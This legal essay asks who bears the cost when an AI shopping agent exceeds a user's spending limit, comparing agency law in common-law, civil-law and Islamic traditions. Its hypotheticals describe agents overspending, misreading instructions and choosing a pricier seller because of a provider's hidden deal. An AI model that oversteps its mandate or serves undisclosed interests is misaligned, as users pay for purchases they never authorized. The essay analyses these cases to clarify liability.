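# Unauthorized transactions by AI agents and the law on agents who exceed their authority

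## How AI agents buy for people, and the legal ideas needed to judge them

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as searching websites, accepting terms or paying. The word "agent" here comes from computing and implies no legal status. Shopping is one of the first everyday uses of AI agents. A customer can ask Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to buy a T-shirt once it costs $15 or less, for example. Amazon says the software checks the price regularly and can complete the order with the customer's default payment method when the price reaches the target. *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

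AI agents sometimes buy the wrong thing or pay too much for the right one. People have long sent others to buy things for them, and some of those buyers overspent, so the law already has rules for a situation that looks similar. How well those rules fit software is a harder question.

### From instruction to delivery

The user first gives an instruction and sets limits, which together make up the mandate. Limits can be set in the request or in the settings of a payment service. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that an arrangement between the two companies would let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Amazon's version is simpler. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested automatic buying in Amazon's Rufus shopping agent, the user typed a target price and ticked a box labelled "Auto Buy" to confirm it.

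No mandate covers everything. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025), a computer scientist and a legal scholar, point out that their fields share this problem because nobody can list in advance every acceptable act or every constraint that should apply. The person or machine carrying out the task fills the gaps later.

Next the AI agent searches for offers and picks one. It can miss a cheaper seller, rely on an out-of-date price, or choose badly for a reason the user never sees. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The software finds it at $450 and at $425, and takes the $450 offer because the company behind the software has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the limit, but the user pays $25 more than necessary. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority raises similar concerns in a case study of an agent that monitors prices, negotiates,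 switches providers and buys. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the risks include hidden incentives and mistaken decisions to switch.

The next stage is acceptance, when the AI agent clicks through a checkout page and agrees to the seller's terms, including some the user has never read or thought about. Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, lists some of the mistakes an agent can make at this stage and in the choice before it: buying from the wrong merchant, picking a bad substitute, buying at the wrong time, buying more than the user authorized, or signing up for a subscription that renews automatically.

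The AI agent then pays by presenting a card number or a substitute for one, and the payment company checks whether the credential is valid. Some products add a human check at this point. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Without such a check, the agent's permission can be much broader than its task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a payments news site's account of a banking conference, notes that an agent assigned to shop could gain access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. It adds that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, a gap that underlies most of the disputes.

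Delivery is the last step, and a user who set the software running and forgot about it may learn of the purchase only when the box arrives. By then, it may be too late to cancel at little or no cost. The fine print in Modern Retail's test gave users 24 hours to cancel before shipping. Once the goods have shipped and the payment has gone through, someone will have to bear the cost of undoing the purchase.

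### A laptop for $950

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy a specific laptop model for at most $800. The agent buys that model for $950, with no right to a refund, when the market price is $900.

The agent paid $950 for the laptop, $150 more than the user's $800 limit. Only $50 of that is a bad bargain, because the market price was $900. The other $100 is the gap between the user's limit and the market price. An agent that kept to the limit would most likely have bought no laptop, so the size of the loss depends on what the user now wants. A user who is glad to have the laptop has lost perhaps $50. One who would never have paid more than $800 has lost more than that, up to the whole $950 if the laptop is of no use to them and they cannot resell it.

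The terms of the purchase also matter. The agent exceeded the user's price limit and, without any instruction about refunds, chose the strictest refund terms available.

### Four kinds of wrong purchase

Four different events could put that $950 charge, or a similar one, on a card statement, and people often confuse them.

A stranger may have stolen the user's password, or the digital token that lets the AI agent pay, and ordered the laptop for themselves. This is ordinary fraud, however sophisticated the theft, because the user never entrusted the purchase to anyone.

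The AI agent may have exceeded its limit, as in the laptop purchase. Here the user did delegate a task to the software, which worked through its proper channels, but the result exceeded a limit the user had stated.

An agent may also stay within its spending limit but misread what the user wants, for example by paying $790 for the right model with a keyboard in a language the user cannot type. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The software books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer that drops the checked bags. Every payment was authorized and every merchant delivered what was ordered. However, if the user had named the weekend, the flights violated an express instruction, just as overspending would have.

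Finally, the AI agent may have done exactly what it was told, but the user has since changed their mind, perhaps because a better laptop came out the following week.

FBT Gibbons divides the same transactions into three classes: unauthorized, plainly authorized (including those the user later regrets), and a middle class it calls "misauthorized", where the user did delegate to the agent but the outcome still feels unauthorized. The firm expects many of the important disputes to fall in the middle class. That seems right, but the class combines exceeded limits with misread wishes, which are proved differently. The instruction and the receipt can show that an agent exceeded an $800 limit, but showing that it misread a wish requires establishing what the user meant and whether a sensible helper would have understood it.

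The firm also warns that the parties will dispute which class a purchase belongs to, a problem for any such scheme. A user who regrets buying a laptop has reason to say that the software misunderstood, while a bank has reason to treat everything short of theft as authorized. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, the head of an identity-verification company says that banks do treat it that way, much as if the customer had handed a friend the card. This is one executive's description, not a bank's contract, but KSL reports that several large banks take a milder view, that the user may have to pay such charges.

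### Principal, legal agent and third party

The older rules concern three people. A principal is the person for whom someone else acts. A legal agent is a person who acts for the principal and has the legal power to bind them. The third party deals with the legal agent and is typically a seller. Under the American definition that Riedl and Desai quote, the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so.

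The main question between a principal and a legal agent is how much power the principal gave. Lawyers call this power actual authority, and it includes whatever the legal agent can reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a document that must arrive by 10 a.m., with at most $100 to spend on sending it. A courier charges $95 and the postal service $75. A legal agent who doubts that the postal service will deliver on time and pays $95 for the courier has probably acted within authority, even though nobody mentioned couriers. A legal agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the principal the extra $50. The legal agent must also be loyal, which rules out secret profits, and the principal must reimburse proper expenses.

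If the legal agent discloses the principal and has authority, the contract is between the principal and the seller, and the legal agent is not a party to it. Under apparent authority, a principal can be bound by a contract even without having given actual authority. Riedl and Desai's example is an employee with the title of vice president of operations, a matching business card and a purchase order bearing that title. A seller may rely on those signs because the principal is the one in a position to control them.

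A legal agent and the third party usually owe each other nothing once the deal is made. But a legal agent who conceals that there is a principal can be sued for the price, and one who acts without authority is liable for the seller's loss, because the law treats anyone who acts for another as promising that they have the authority to do so.

When an AI agent makes the purchase, the user takes the principal's place and the merchant takes the third party's, so two of the three relations involve software that cannot be sued. The software never consented to anything in the legal sense, and it has no money to repay the extra $50. Riedl and Desai themselves stress that a human agent who misbehaves risks financial and even criminal penalties, while software does not. The purchase also involves the provider (the company that supplies the AI agent), which designed the agent and may profit from it,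 and a payment company, which moved the money. FBT Gibbons observes that each party will hold part of the evidence. The provider has the prompts and settings, the merchant has the order, the payment company has its authorization data, and the user may have little more than a rough memory and an account page.

### Three bodies of law

Common law grew out of the decisions of English courts and remains the basis of private law in England, most of the United States, Canada, Australia, India and elsewhere. Judges develop the rules by deciding cases, later courts follow those decisions, and legislatures add statutes. Because the rules are spread across thousands of judgments, lawyers rely on summaries. The main summary of US agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts cite it often,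 though it does not bind them.

Civil law here means the family of legal systems that work from comprehensive codes and trace much of their content to Roman law. France's code dates from 1804, and Germany's took effect in 1900. Judges in these systems start from an article of the code, although earlier decisions carry considerable weight in practice. The family covers continental Europe, Latin America and much of the Middle East and East Asia, but some of its members also draw on other legal traditions. Egypt's Civil Code of 1949 follows the French model, yet under its first article judges turn to the principles of Islamic law when neither legislation nor custom covers a point.

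Islamic law is mainly the work of jurists, who derived rules from the Quran and from reports of the Prophet's words and conduct. Their disagreements led to different schools, and the four main Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. The jurists called the contract of agency *wakala*, and they called someone who deals with another person's property or affairs without authority a *fuduli*.

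The Majalla, the civil code of the Ottoman Empire, makes these rules easier to consult. A commission under the statesman Ahmed Cevdet Pasha issued it between 1869 and 1876, in sixteen books and 1,851 articles. The commission took the code's substance from the Hanafi school, occasionally preferring another opinion as better suited to the times. The code stayed in force in Turkey until 1926 and in Iraq until 1953. Its eleventh book covers agency, mostly through short rules with worked examples. In one example, a man appoints an agent to sell his watch for a thousand piastres, and the agent may not sell it for less.

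The other text is modern and comes from AAOIFI, the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions, a standard-setter based in Bahrain. Its Shari'ah standards set out which contracts Islamic banks may use and on what conditions, and one standard covers agency and the *fuduli* (spelled *fodooli* there). Regulators in some countries make the standards compulsory, and banks elsewhere adopt them by choice. The standards show what present-day scholars accept for finance, whereas the Majalla gives one school's rules in the form a state once enforced.

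### Two routes

Whichever of these bodies of law applies, a court must first decide whose act the purchase of the $950 laptop was, a question called attribution. There are two main ways to answer it.

The court can treat the software as a tool, like a web browser. The order is then the user's own act, as if the user had typed in $950. No one exceeded any authority, because only the user acted. The $800 limit is only evidence of what the user intended, and a user who wants to escape the contract has to rely on the rules about error or on any right to cancel that every buyer has.

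Alternatively, the court can treat the software like a legal agent without supposing that it is a person. The $800 is then the limit of the software's actual authority, and the purchase exceeds it. The merchant can still hold the user to the contract by showing that the user made the AI agent appear to have the power to spend that much. The user can also approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, and might do so if they want the laptop and accept the price. If neither happens, the contract does not bind the user, and the merchant has to find another way to recover its money.

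Whether the law treats the AI agent as a tool or as something like a legal agent matters most when the agent has broken a limit. If it was a tool, the user starts out owing $950 and must find a reason to be let off, whereas under the agency view the merchant must find a reason to hold the user to the price. The choice matters little when a thief placed the order, which is normally not the user's purchase on either view, or when the agent followed the instruction exactly, which binds a user who has merely changed their mind. Cases where the agent misread the user's wishes fall in between, since a court taking the agency view would still have to decide whether the instruction, reasonably understood, allowed what the software did.

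## Whether software can be a legal agent, and whose act its purchase is

A third kind of helper, the messenger, falls between the tool and the legal agent and carries a decision that the sender has made. Statutes on electronic commerce mostly treat software as a tool, while several scholars would treat AI agents at least somewhat more like legal agents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned investors in a November 2026 securities filing that it is unclear whether, and when, an AI agent's actions bind the user or the business that deploys it (quoted in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

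### Software as a tool

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) attempts a general rule. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model commercial laws for states to adopt, completed it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators. It is not binding until a state enacts it.

Article 5 removes an old doubt by providing that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the automated system did. The laptop buyer therefore cannot get out of the contract by proving that they were asleep when the order went through. The definition of an automated system includes systems whose output varies for the same input, so it covers AI agents built on language models.

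Article 7 determines whose act the order was. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for attribution, perhaps in the rules of a platform they both use, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

The guide leaves the buyer little room to argue from the words "for that purpose" that they used the software only to buy at $800 or less, and so a purchase above that price is not theirs. The test is objective and attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefits from the result. The user need not have known about the individual steps. The user is still the natural choice even though control over the parameters might point to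 the provider, which typically decides how the software searches and when it stops to ask. UNCITRAL wrote the article on the assumption that people would use systems run by outside companies and have little control over the programming, and it left claims against those companies to other law.

Attribution here only links the output to a person rather than to the machine. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and it avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might suggest a will. Ordinary contract law, including the rules on mistake, determines whether the user then owes $950.

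UNCITRAL writes in the guide that article 7 "is not intended to displace the law of agency". Nothing in the passage makes the software itself the agent, though a user might argue from that sentence alone that the software was an agent and broke its limit. The next sentence is about a person who uses the system on somebody else's behalf. If an office manager orders laptops for an employer through an AI agent, for example, the order is the manager's act, and agency law decides whether the manager could bind the employer.

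American law reached a similar position 25 years earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that most states have enacted, uses the term "electronic agent", but its drafters' comments explain that this means a machine that functions as a tool. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters count what a person's electronic agent does as that person's act. Under the Massachusetts version of Section 14, published by the state's Legislature as *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. That covers an AI agent ordering from an automated checkout. The drafters found the necessary intention in how the machine is programmed and used.

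The drafters' comments are less absolute than the label "tool" suggests. They give three examples of orders that count as a person's own: the person types their name on an emailed order, an employee types it "pursuant to authority", or the person's computer places an order when inventory data fall within set parameters. None of these covers an order that breaks a limit, because the employee acts within the authority given and the computer operates within its parameters. The drafters write that, as a general rule, whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results. But they also foresaw programs that would learn and devise new instructions, and they expected that courts might then read the definition of an electronic agent differently. Section 9 also makes the effect of an attributed record depend on the context and surrounding circumstances. An American court that wanted to give the $800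 limit some weight could find some support in these passages, although the comments are guidance, not law.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, and it replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of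 the airline's website. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Blycha and colleagues read the ruling as directly refusing to treat an AI system as a responsible party in its own right. That reading is fair, but the ruling does little to settle whether software is a tool or an agent. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract, the software belonged to the seller, and nobody had to decide whether it had exceeded a limit. The airline would probably also have lost if a human employee had given the same advice, since companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers on the job.

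### Software as a messenger

The Ottoman Majalla distinguishes messengers from legal agents by who makes the deal. Under article 1450, a messenger passes information between two people but has no part in the matter. In an example from article 1454, A sends B to tell a horse dealer that A wants to buy a certain horse. The dealer names a price and asks B to report it to A and take the horse along. When A accepts, the sale is between A and the dealer, and B is only an intermediary. Under article 1455, a servant who buys goods from a merchant on the master's orders is an agent for purchase, while one who only collects what the master has bought is a messenger.

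The horse sale closely resembles a purchase through an AI agent that must ask before it pays, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet does. If the software finds the laptop at $950, shows the user the offer and waits for approval, it has carried a proposal one way and an acceptance the other. The user has decided to buy at $950, and the $800 is only what the user had in mind earlier. Software with permission to order by itself is more than a messenger, because it chooses the seller, settles on the price and accepts the refund terms instead of the user. The same product can therefore be a messenger for one purchase and something more for the next, depending on a setting.

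The law requires little of a messenger, so the role suits software. Under article 1462, the rights under the contract belong to the person who sent the messenger, and the messenger has no concern with them. If a debtor sends money and it perishes on the way, article 1464 puts the loss on whichever party the messenger belonged to, the debtor or the creditor. Shopping software is not always the buyer's messenger. Amazon supplies Alexa for Shopping and also sells goods, so a customer might argue that the seller's messenger garbled the order.

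That would be an argument by analogy, because the article concerns lost money, not altered words. The laptop purchase raises a more basic difficulty, because the user said $800 at most but the message that reached the merchant said $950, so nobody sent the message that arrived. The Majalla's articles on messengers contain no rule for a message that changes on the way.

### Software as a legal agent

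Both the Majalla and the American Restatement allow people with limited legal capacity to act as agents. Article 1458 of the Majalla requires an agent to be of sound mind and "perfect understanding", but not to have reached puberty. A child who understands the business can buy for an adult, and the rights under the contract then concern the adult, not the child. Section 3.05 of the Restatement, in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, ordinarily allows "any person" to receive the power to affect someone else's legal relations. The actor's capacity matters only for the actor's own duties and liabilities, so someone who could not be held to a contract of their own may still make a binding one for somebody else.

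This weakens the objection that software cannot bind anybody because nobody can sue it, since there is little to gain from suing a child with no money either. But the child is a person, and the Restatement requires an agent to be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. It classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Being open to a lawsuit would not be enough to change that. Maritime law sometimes holds a ship itself liable, but the ship does not appoint agents or direct the lawyer who defends it, and agency law treats it as an instrumentality too.

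Software might seem to have a better chance under the Majalla, because the test in article 1458 is about understanding, although article 1449 too assumes a person when it describes agency as one person empowering another. If understanding means knowing what a sale does and telling a fair price from a bad one, a current language model can explain both better than most children. But few people would confidently say that software understands in the sense of having a mind that grasps its own situation and can answer for its choices. The jurists who wrote the rule had no need to separate these two meanings.

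The Majalla requires more of an agent than understanding. The agent must accept the appointment, although under article 1451 silently starting the task is enough, and an AI agent outwardly does that. Article 1461 is harder for software to satisfy, because an agent who buys without mentioning the principal must pay the seller from the agent's own property, even before the principal has handed over the money. If the agent pays more than the limit, the agent owns the goods under article 1479. Software cannot own money or goods, so the Majalla's rule on overspending cannot apply unchanged when the agent is software. Somebody else would have to take the goods and pay for them.

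The law could give software legal personhood, as it has with companies, which can be principals or agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, no AI system has legal personhood so far. The closest exceptions are in places such as Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, which recognise certain organisations that run partly on code, but they recognise only the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it.

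Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act in practice without legal personhood, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it. Making the agent a legal person would give the laptop contract a named party, but it would not supply the missing $150 or anyone to question about the overspend.

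### How far to take the comparison with human agents

Some scholars would apply agency law to programs without treating them as legal persons. The philosopher Samir Chopra has concluded that the law need not treat artificial agents as persons to account for their contracts, and that doing so would not be desirable. His *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?* proposes making sufficiently sophisticated programs the legal agents of the people who use them. The proposal is meant more to protect users and the people they deal with than to give programs rights, because agency law already has rules for resolving those people's claims.

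Chopra later wrote a book on the subject with Laurence White. In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra describes the book's goal as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". The publisher goes further and presents Chopra and White as arguing for personhood, so their case may extend beyond agency without personhood.

A court could apply agency law's rules on authority to software without applying the rest of the doctrine. Whether the user gave authority to spend $950 and whether the user led the merchant to think so are questions about the user and the merchant, and answering them doesn't require the software to have rights or obligations. The rules that do require the agent to be a person mostly govern dealings between principal and agent, such as consent, loyalty and repayment.

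Defenders of the tool view reply that there is no need to borrow from agency law. If the order is simply the user's act, the user must pay the merchant, and contract law can resolve any other questions. This works well for the merchant but less well for the user, whom Chopra also wants to protect, because on the tool view setting a limit gives the user very little protection.

Riedl and Desai ask how agency law might at least inform good practice when software replaces a human agent, which is a narrower question than whether the software is a legal agent. They call software that exceeds a user's wishes the "errant tool problem", and one of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Computer scientists treat gaps in instructions as a problem of value alignment, the effort to make a system act in line with human values even when its stated objective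 is incomplete. A sensible unstated instruction for buying groceries is to get the best price, but after an outbreak of bird flu the software has to weigh expensive eggs against no eggs. Agency law has long dealt with that kind of judgment, and designers can learn from it whether or not a court would call the software an agent. This use of agency law avoids the objections about personhood, but it does not determine who must pay for an unauthorized purchase.

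In the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and co-authors argue that even a loose comparison can do harm, because consumers will take the software for their legal agent, bound to be loyal and responsible for its mistakes. Branding and conversational interfaces encourage this belief. But several parties steer the software. One company may train the model, another may host it, and a developer adds instructions that can override the user's, so the software cannot give the user undivided loyalty. Nor can the threat of liability deter it directly.

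The authors offer no survey or experiment to show that consumers actually make this mistake, so the warning rests on its plausibility. They also concede that people now delegate outcomes to AI agents and not just clicks, which makes human agents a better comparison than older digital services. But they would treat the company that provides the software as the legal agent, not the software itself. In their example of a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts for new writers, the agency is the writer's legal agent. When a traveller tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight for under $300, however, the software acts for the airline, and the traveller is a third party.

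Treating the provider as the legal agent would solve the capacity problem, since a company is a legal person, owns property and can accept an appointment. The $800 cap would then limit the company's authority. But a provider may have agreed only to supply software, and *Agents Aren't Agents* itself notes that providers can use their terms of service to narrow the duties they owe.

Riedl and Desai also caution against equating software with a human agent, so the two papers disagree less than they first seem to. Their disagreement about loyalty mostly doesn't affect the laptop purchase, because an $800 limit is clear no matter how many other parties have given the software instructions.

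### The $950 order if software is only a tool

If software is strictly a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the user owes the $950 by default, and the Model Law does little to change that. Article 7 attributes the order to the user even if the price is a surprise, and under article 5 the user can't object that no human approved it. The merchant saw an ordinary order, and contract law generally holds people to what their conduct conveys rather than what they privately intended. The user might still avoid the debt under the general rules on error and cancellation, or under the Model Law's optional article 8 on unexpected actions if the state has adopted it.

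If a friend with the same instruction had agreed to pay $950 on the user's behalf, the merchant would have needed to prove apparent authority. So the merchant is better off when the user sends software instead, even though the instruction and the overspend are the same.

The reasons for the difference are that the user chose the software, might have been able to put a hard cap on the payment, and knew about the $800 when the merchant did not. UNCITRAL starts from a related principle, that a party using an automated system in its trade-related activities bears the risk of the output. This principle is easier to accept for a wholesaler than for someone buying one laptop, and consumer-protection rules override the Model Law where the two conflict.

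The gap may be narrower in practice, because a merchant who reasonably relied on an appearance of authority that the user had created would also win under agency law. The tool view mainly adds protection for merchants who cannot show such an appearance or who had reason to doubt the order. Merchants who had reason to doubt may lose some of that protection under the rules on mistake.

Under the tool view, a limit can still matter if the merchant can see it. Suppose the order came with a signed mandate, a cryptographically signed record of the user's instruction, that capped the price at $800. The merchant would have received two inconsistent statements through the same tool, an order at $950 and a refusal to pay more than $800. A court could doubt that the user had agreed to the higher price without relying on the idea of authority. Buyers and sellers might also agree in advance under article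 7, through a shopping platform's rules, that an order is attributed to the user only if it falls within the recorded limit.

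## How definite an instruction and a contract must be

A recorded limit helps the user only if the instruction behind it was clear enough to carry out. Instructions to AI agents often leave a lot open, and so do some of the contracts the agents make, but these are separate problems. If a user types "get me something nice" and the software buys a particular vase for $300, the instruction is vague but the contract with the seller is definite. A user may instead name a specific streaming service, and the software may sign up on terms that let the price change every month.

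In Islamic law, *jahala* is lack of knowledge about the subject of a contract or mandate, and jurists tolerate it when it is minor. *Gharar* is excessive uncertainty about what the parties are exchanging, and it invalidates many contracts.

### What an agent has to be told

Under article 1459 of the Majalla, people can appoint an agent for anything they could do themselves, from buying and selling to bringing a lawsuit, but the subject matter "must be known". Article 1468 applies this to purchases. The agent must know enough to carry out the task, so the principal must state the kind of thing wanted. If that kind comes in several sorts, the principal must also state the sort or the price.

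In the article's main example, a principal who wants cloth for clothes has to say whether it should be striped or something else, and then either name a sort, such as Damascus or Indian, or give a price per roll. The appointment is invalid if the principal asks only for a piece of cloth, or for striped cloth with no sort or price.

Article 1469 defines "kind" narrowly. Goods that differ in material, purpose or manufacture differ in kind, so cotton cloth and linen cloth are different kinds, and so are the wool and the skin of the same sheep. By that measure a laptop and a tablet are probably different kinds, and a request for "a computer" might be too vague.

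Articles 1473 to 1478 deal with particular goods. The principal need not describe milk, because the word means the kind normally used in the district. An agent told to buy rice may buy any sort on the market. But an agent sent to buy a house must know the district and the price, and the principal must state the price of a pearl or a red ruby. For grain and other goods sold by quantity, the principal must give either the quantity or the amount to spend.

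The code doesn't explain why milk needs so little description and a ruby so much, but the examples suggest that the detail required depends on how badly a guess could go wrong. An agent told only to buy a ruby knows almost nothing about how much the principal expects to spend. Laptops, which cost from a few hundred dollars to several thousand, are more like cloth than milk. Printer paper is like grain, since custom settles the sheet size but the instruction has to give the number of reams.

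Under Article 1478, the principal need not specify whether the goods should be of the best, middling or lowest grade, but the purchase must suit the principal's position. An agent buying for a man who hires out horses may not buy him an Arab horse for 20,000 piastres. That limit would be useful against software that bought a film editor's workstation for a student who had asked for a laptop, even at a fair price.

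An invalid appointment presumably gives the agent no authority, so the purchase would not be the principal's. A user who gives an AI agent a vaguer prompt would therefore have a better argument for not paying. The merchant would have good reason to complain, because it received a definite order and never saw the prompt.

### Why "whatever you think fit" is enough

Article 1468 has an exception for a principal who asks for cloth of "whatever nature or sort the agent may think fit". That request creates a general agency, and the agent may buy any cloth. An instruction to "buy any cloth you like" is therefore valid, even though it describes the cloth no more precisely than "buy cloth", which is invalid.

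The best explanation is that "any cloth you like" gives the agent the choice of cloth, while "buy cloth" does not. Someone who says "buy cloth" probably has a particular cloth in mind, and the agent cannot tell which, so whatever the agent buys may be wrong. When the agent is free to choose, no cloth can be the wrong sort, which leaves much less to argue about.

AAOIFI, the standard-setter for Islamic finance, requires the agent to know the subject matter in clause 3/3/1 of its modern standard on agency, as reproduced in IM Research's *Agency and the Act of an Uncommissioned Agent (Fodooli)*. The clause excuses minor *jahala* (uncertainty) "that does not lead to dispute", as well as temporary uncertainty. It also excuses uncertainty when the principal lets the agent put money into any form of investment, but the agent must still look after the principal's interest and follow custom where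 necessary.

Clause 4/1/2 also bars an agent with absolute authority, meaning authority without specific limits, from buying above the market price or selling below it without the principal's prior consent. The same clause rules out barter and deferred payment, and clause 4/1/1 excludes donations from a general agency unless the principal authorizes them. Under these rules, an AI agent told to buy whatever it thinks best could not choose a buy-now-pay-later plan or round the bill up for charity.

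The market-price limit, though, doesn't cover whether the purchase suits the buyer. A $5,000 watch bought at the market price would satisfy it. The user would have to object on the vaguer ground that the purchase was against their interest, or rely on something like the Majalla's rule about the principal's position.

### General powers in French law and the common law

French law treats broadly worded powers differently. Under article 1155 of the Civil Code, a power defined in general terms covers only "acts of conservation or management" (translated by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*). French lawyers usually contrast these acts with disposing of property, such as selling a house. A power defined specifically covers the acts it names and any accessory acts.

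The Majalla therefore invalidates a vague instruction but gives wide effect to one that is openly unlimited. French law treats a general power as valid but narrow. A French user who told an AI agent to "look after my household" would probably have authorized it to renew the home insurance and replace a broken kettle, but not to sell the car. If the instruction was to buy one particular kettle, paying for ordinary delivery would be an accessory act, but buying a three-year service plan would be much harder to defend as one.

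Common-law courts don't require the principal to name a sort or a price. They fill gaps with implied authority, like the authority to pay $95 for the courier in Riedl and Desai's example. An instruction that would fail under article 1468 may therefore work in London or New York if the circumstances make its meaning clear enough.

English courts have been willing to find a binding contract in very few words. In the UK Supreme Court's *Wells (Respondent) v Devani (Appellant)* (2019), an estate agent, Mr Devani, telephoned Mr Wells, who had seven unsold flats. Mr Devani said he had quoted a commission of 2% plus tax. Nobody said what event would make it payable. He introduced a housing trust that bought the flats for £2.1 million, and Mr Wells refused to pay. The court held that there was a binding contract because anyone would naturally have understood that the commission was payable on completion,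 from the proceeds of the sale.

The case was about an agent's fee rather than an agent's power to bind, so it supports implied authority only by analogy. But Lord Briggs's reasoning applies well to authority too. He noted that the context of a conversation sometimes reveals as much about the essential terms as the words do, or more. People who write short prompts rely on context all the time. It is hard to decide which context counts, though, because software with access to a user's emails and past orders may have far more of it than any human helper, and may draw conclusions the user never expected.

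### Gharar and the contract with the seller

Once the AI agent has chosen something, the contract itself has to be definite enough. In Islamic law the main obstacle is the prohibition of *gharar*, which rests on hadith, the reports of the Prophet's words and conduct. Al-Qarafi, a jurist of the Maliki school who died in 1285, wrote that sound hadiths report that the Prophet prohibited the sale of *gharar* and of the unknown. Al-Shafi'i applied the prohibition to every type of transaction, while Malik exempted some.

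Afridi's *Recalibrating Takāful's Compass to Mālikī Sources*, an article on Islamic insurance, translates al-Qarafi's passage and draws a test from it. The *gharar* rules apply to any transaction that involves bargaining, that people use to make wealth grow, or that aims at acquiring wealth. A pure gift has none of these features. If someone gives away a stray camel and nobody finds it, the recipient has lost nothing, whereas a buyer would have lost the price.

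An online purchase is plainly an exchange, so the rules apply to it. Al-Qarafi's test only determines whether they apply, so a judge still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. On that question, Afridi relies mostly on examples. A camel not yet picked out from among many involves minor *gharar*, because custom sets average quality as the standard. A stray camel involves major *gharar*, because the buyer may get no camel. Jurists generally treat doubt about whether something exists as worse than doubt about its quantity or delivery date.

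Custom can settle some terms that a contract leaves uncertain. If a porter agrees to carry goods and nobody specifies the load or the route, local practice can fill in both. But when two co-owners of a house agreed that the survivor would have the benefit of the other's share, Malik held the arrangement invalid, since no custom can determine who will die first. The modern jurist al-Siddiq al-Darir, who wrote on *gharar* (contractual uncertainty), acknowledged that the line is hard to draw between such extremes.

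A refurbished laptop sold as "good condition" resembles the unspecified camel, because people in the trade know roughly what the phrase means. A sealed "mystery box" that might contain a laptop or a phone case is much closer to the stray camel. An AI agent could buy either while following an instruction that is valid under the Majalla.

### When the price is still open

Western legal systems have similar rules on certainty, but they more often fill in an open term than strike down the contract. Article 1163 of the French Civil Code requires a performance to be determined or determinable. A performance is determinable if it can be worked out from the contract, usage or the parties' earlier dealings without further agreement. Under articles 1164 and 1165, one party may fix the price alone in framework contracts and contracts for services, but must give reasons if the other challenges the amount.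 Neither article covers an ordinary one-off sale of a laptop.

Section 315 of the *German Civil Code* (Federal Ministry of Justice) covers contracts that leave one party to specify what is due. In case of doubt, that party must use reasonable discretion, and its decision binds the other side only if it is equitable. If it is not, a court sets the term. If the parties instead leave the decision to an outsider, it binds them under section 319 unless it is "evidently inequitable". An independent pricing service that the buyer and seller agreed to use might count as such an outsider.

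In American law, section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term*, allows a sale with no settled price if the parties intended to make a contract. If they said nothing about the price, or meant to agree on it later and failed, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. A party with the power to fix the price must do so in good faith. If the parties did not mean to be bound until they had settled the price, there is no contract, and the buyer must return the goods or pay their reasonable value.

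In English law, section 8 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* similarly requires a buyer to pay a reasonable price when the contract does not determine one. Agreements that expressly leave the price to be settled later have been harder to enforce. In *May & Butcher v The King*, the House of Lords held that an agreement of this kind for surplus tents was not a contract. The statutory rule did not apply because the parties had said they would agree on the price, rather than leaving it unmentioned.

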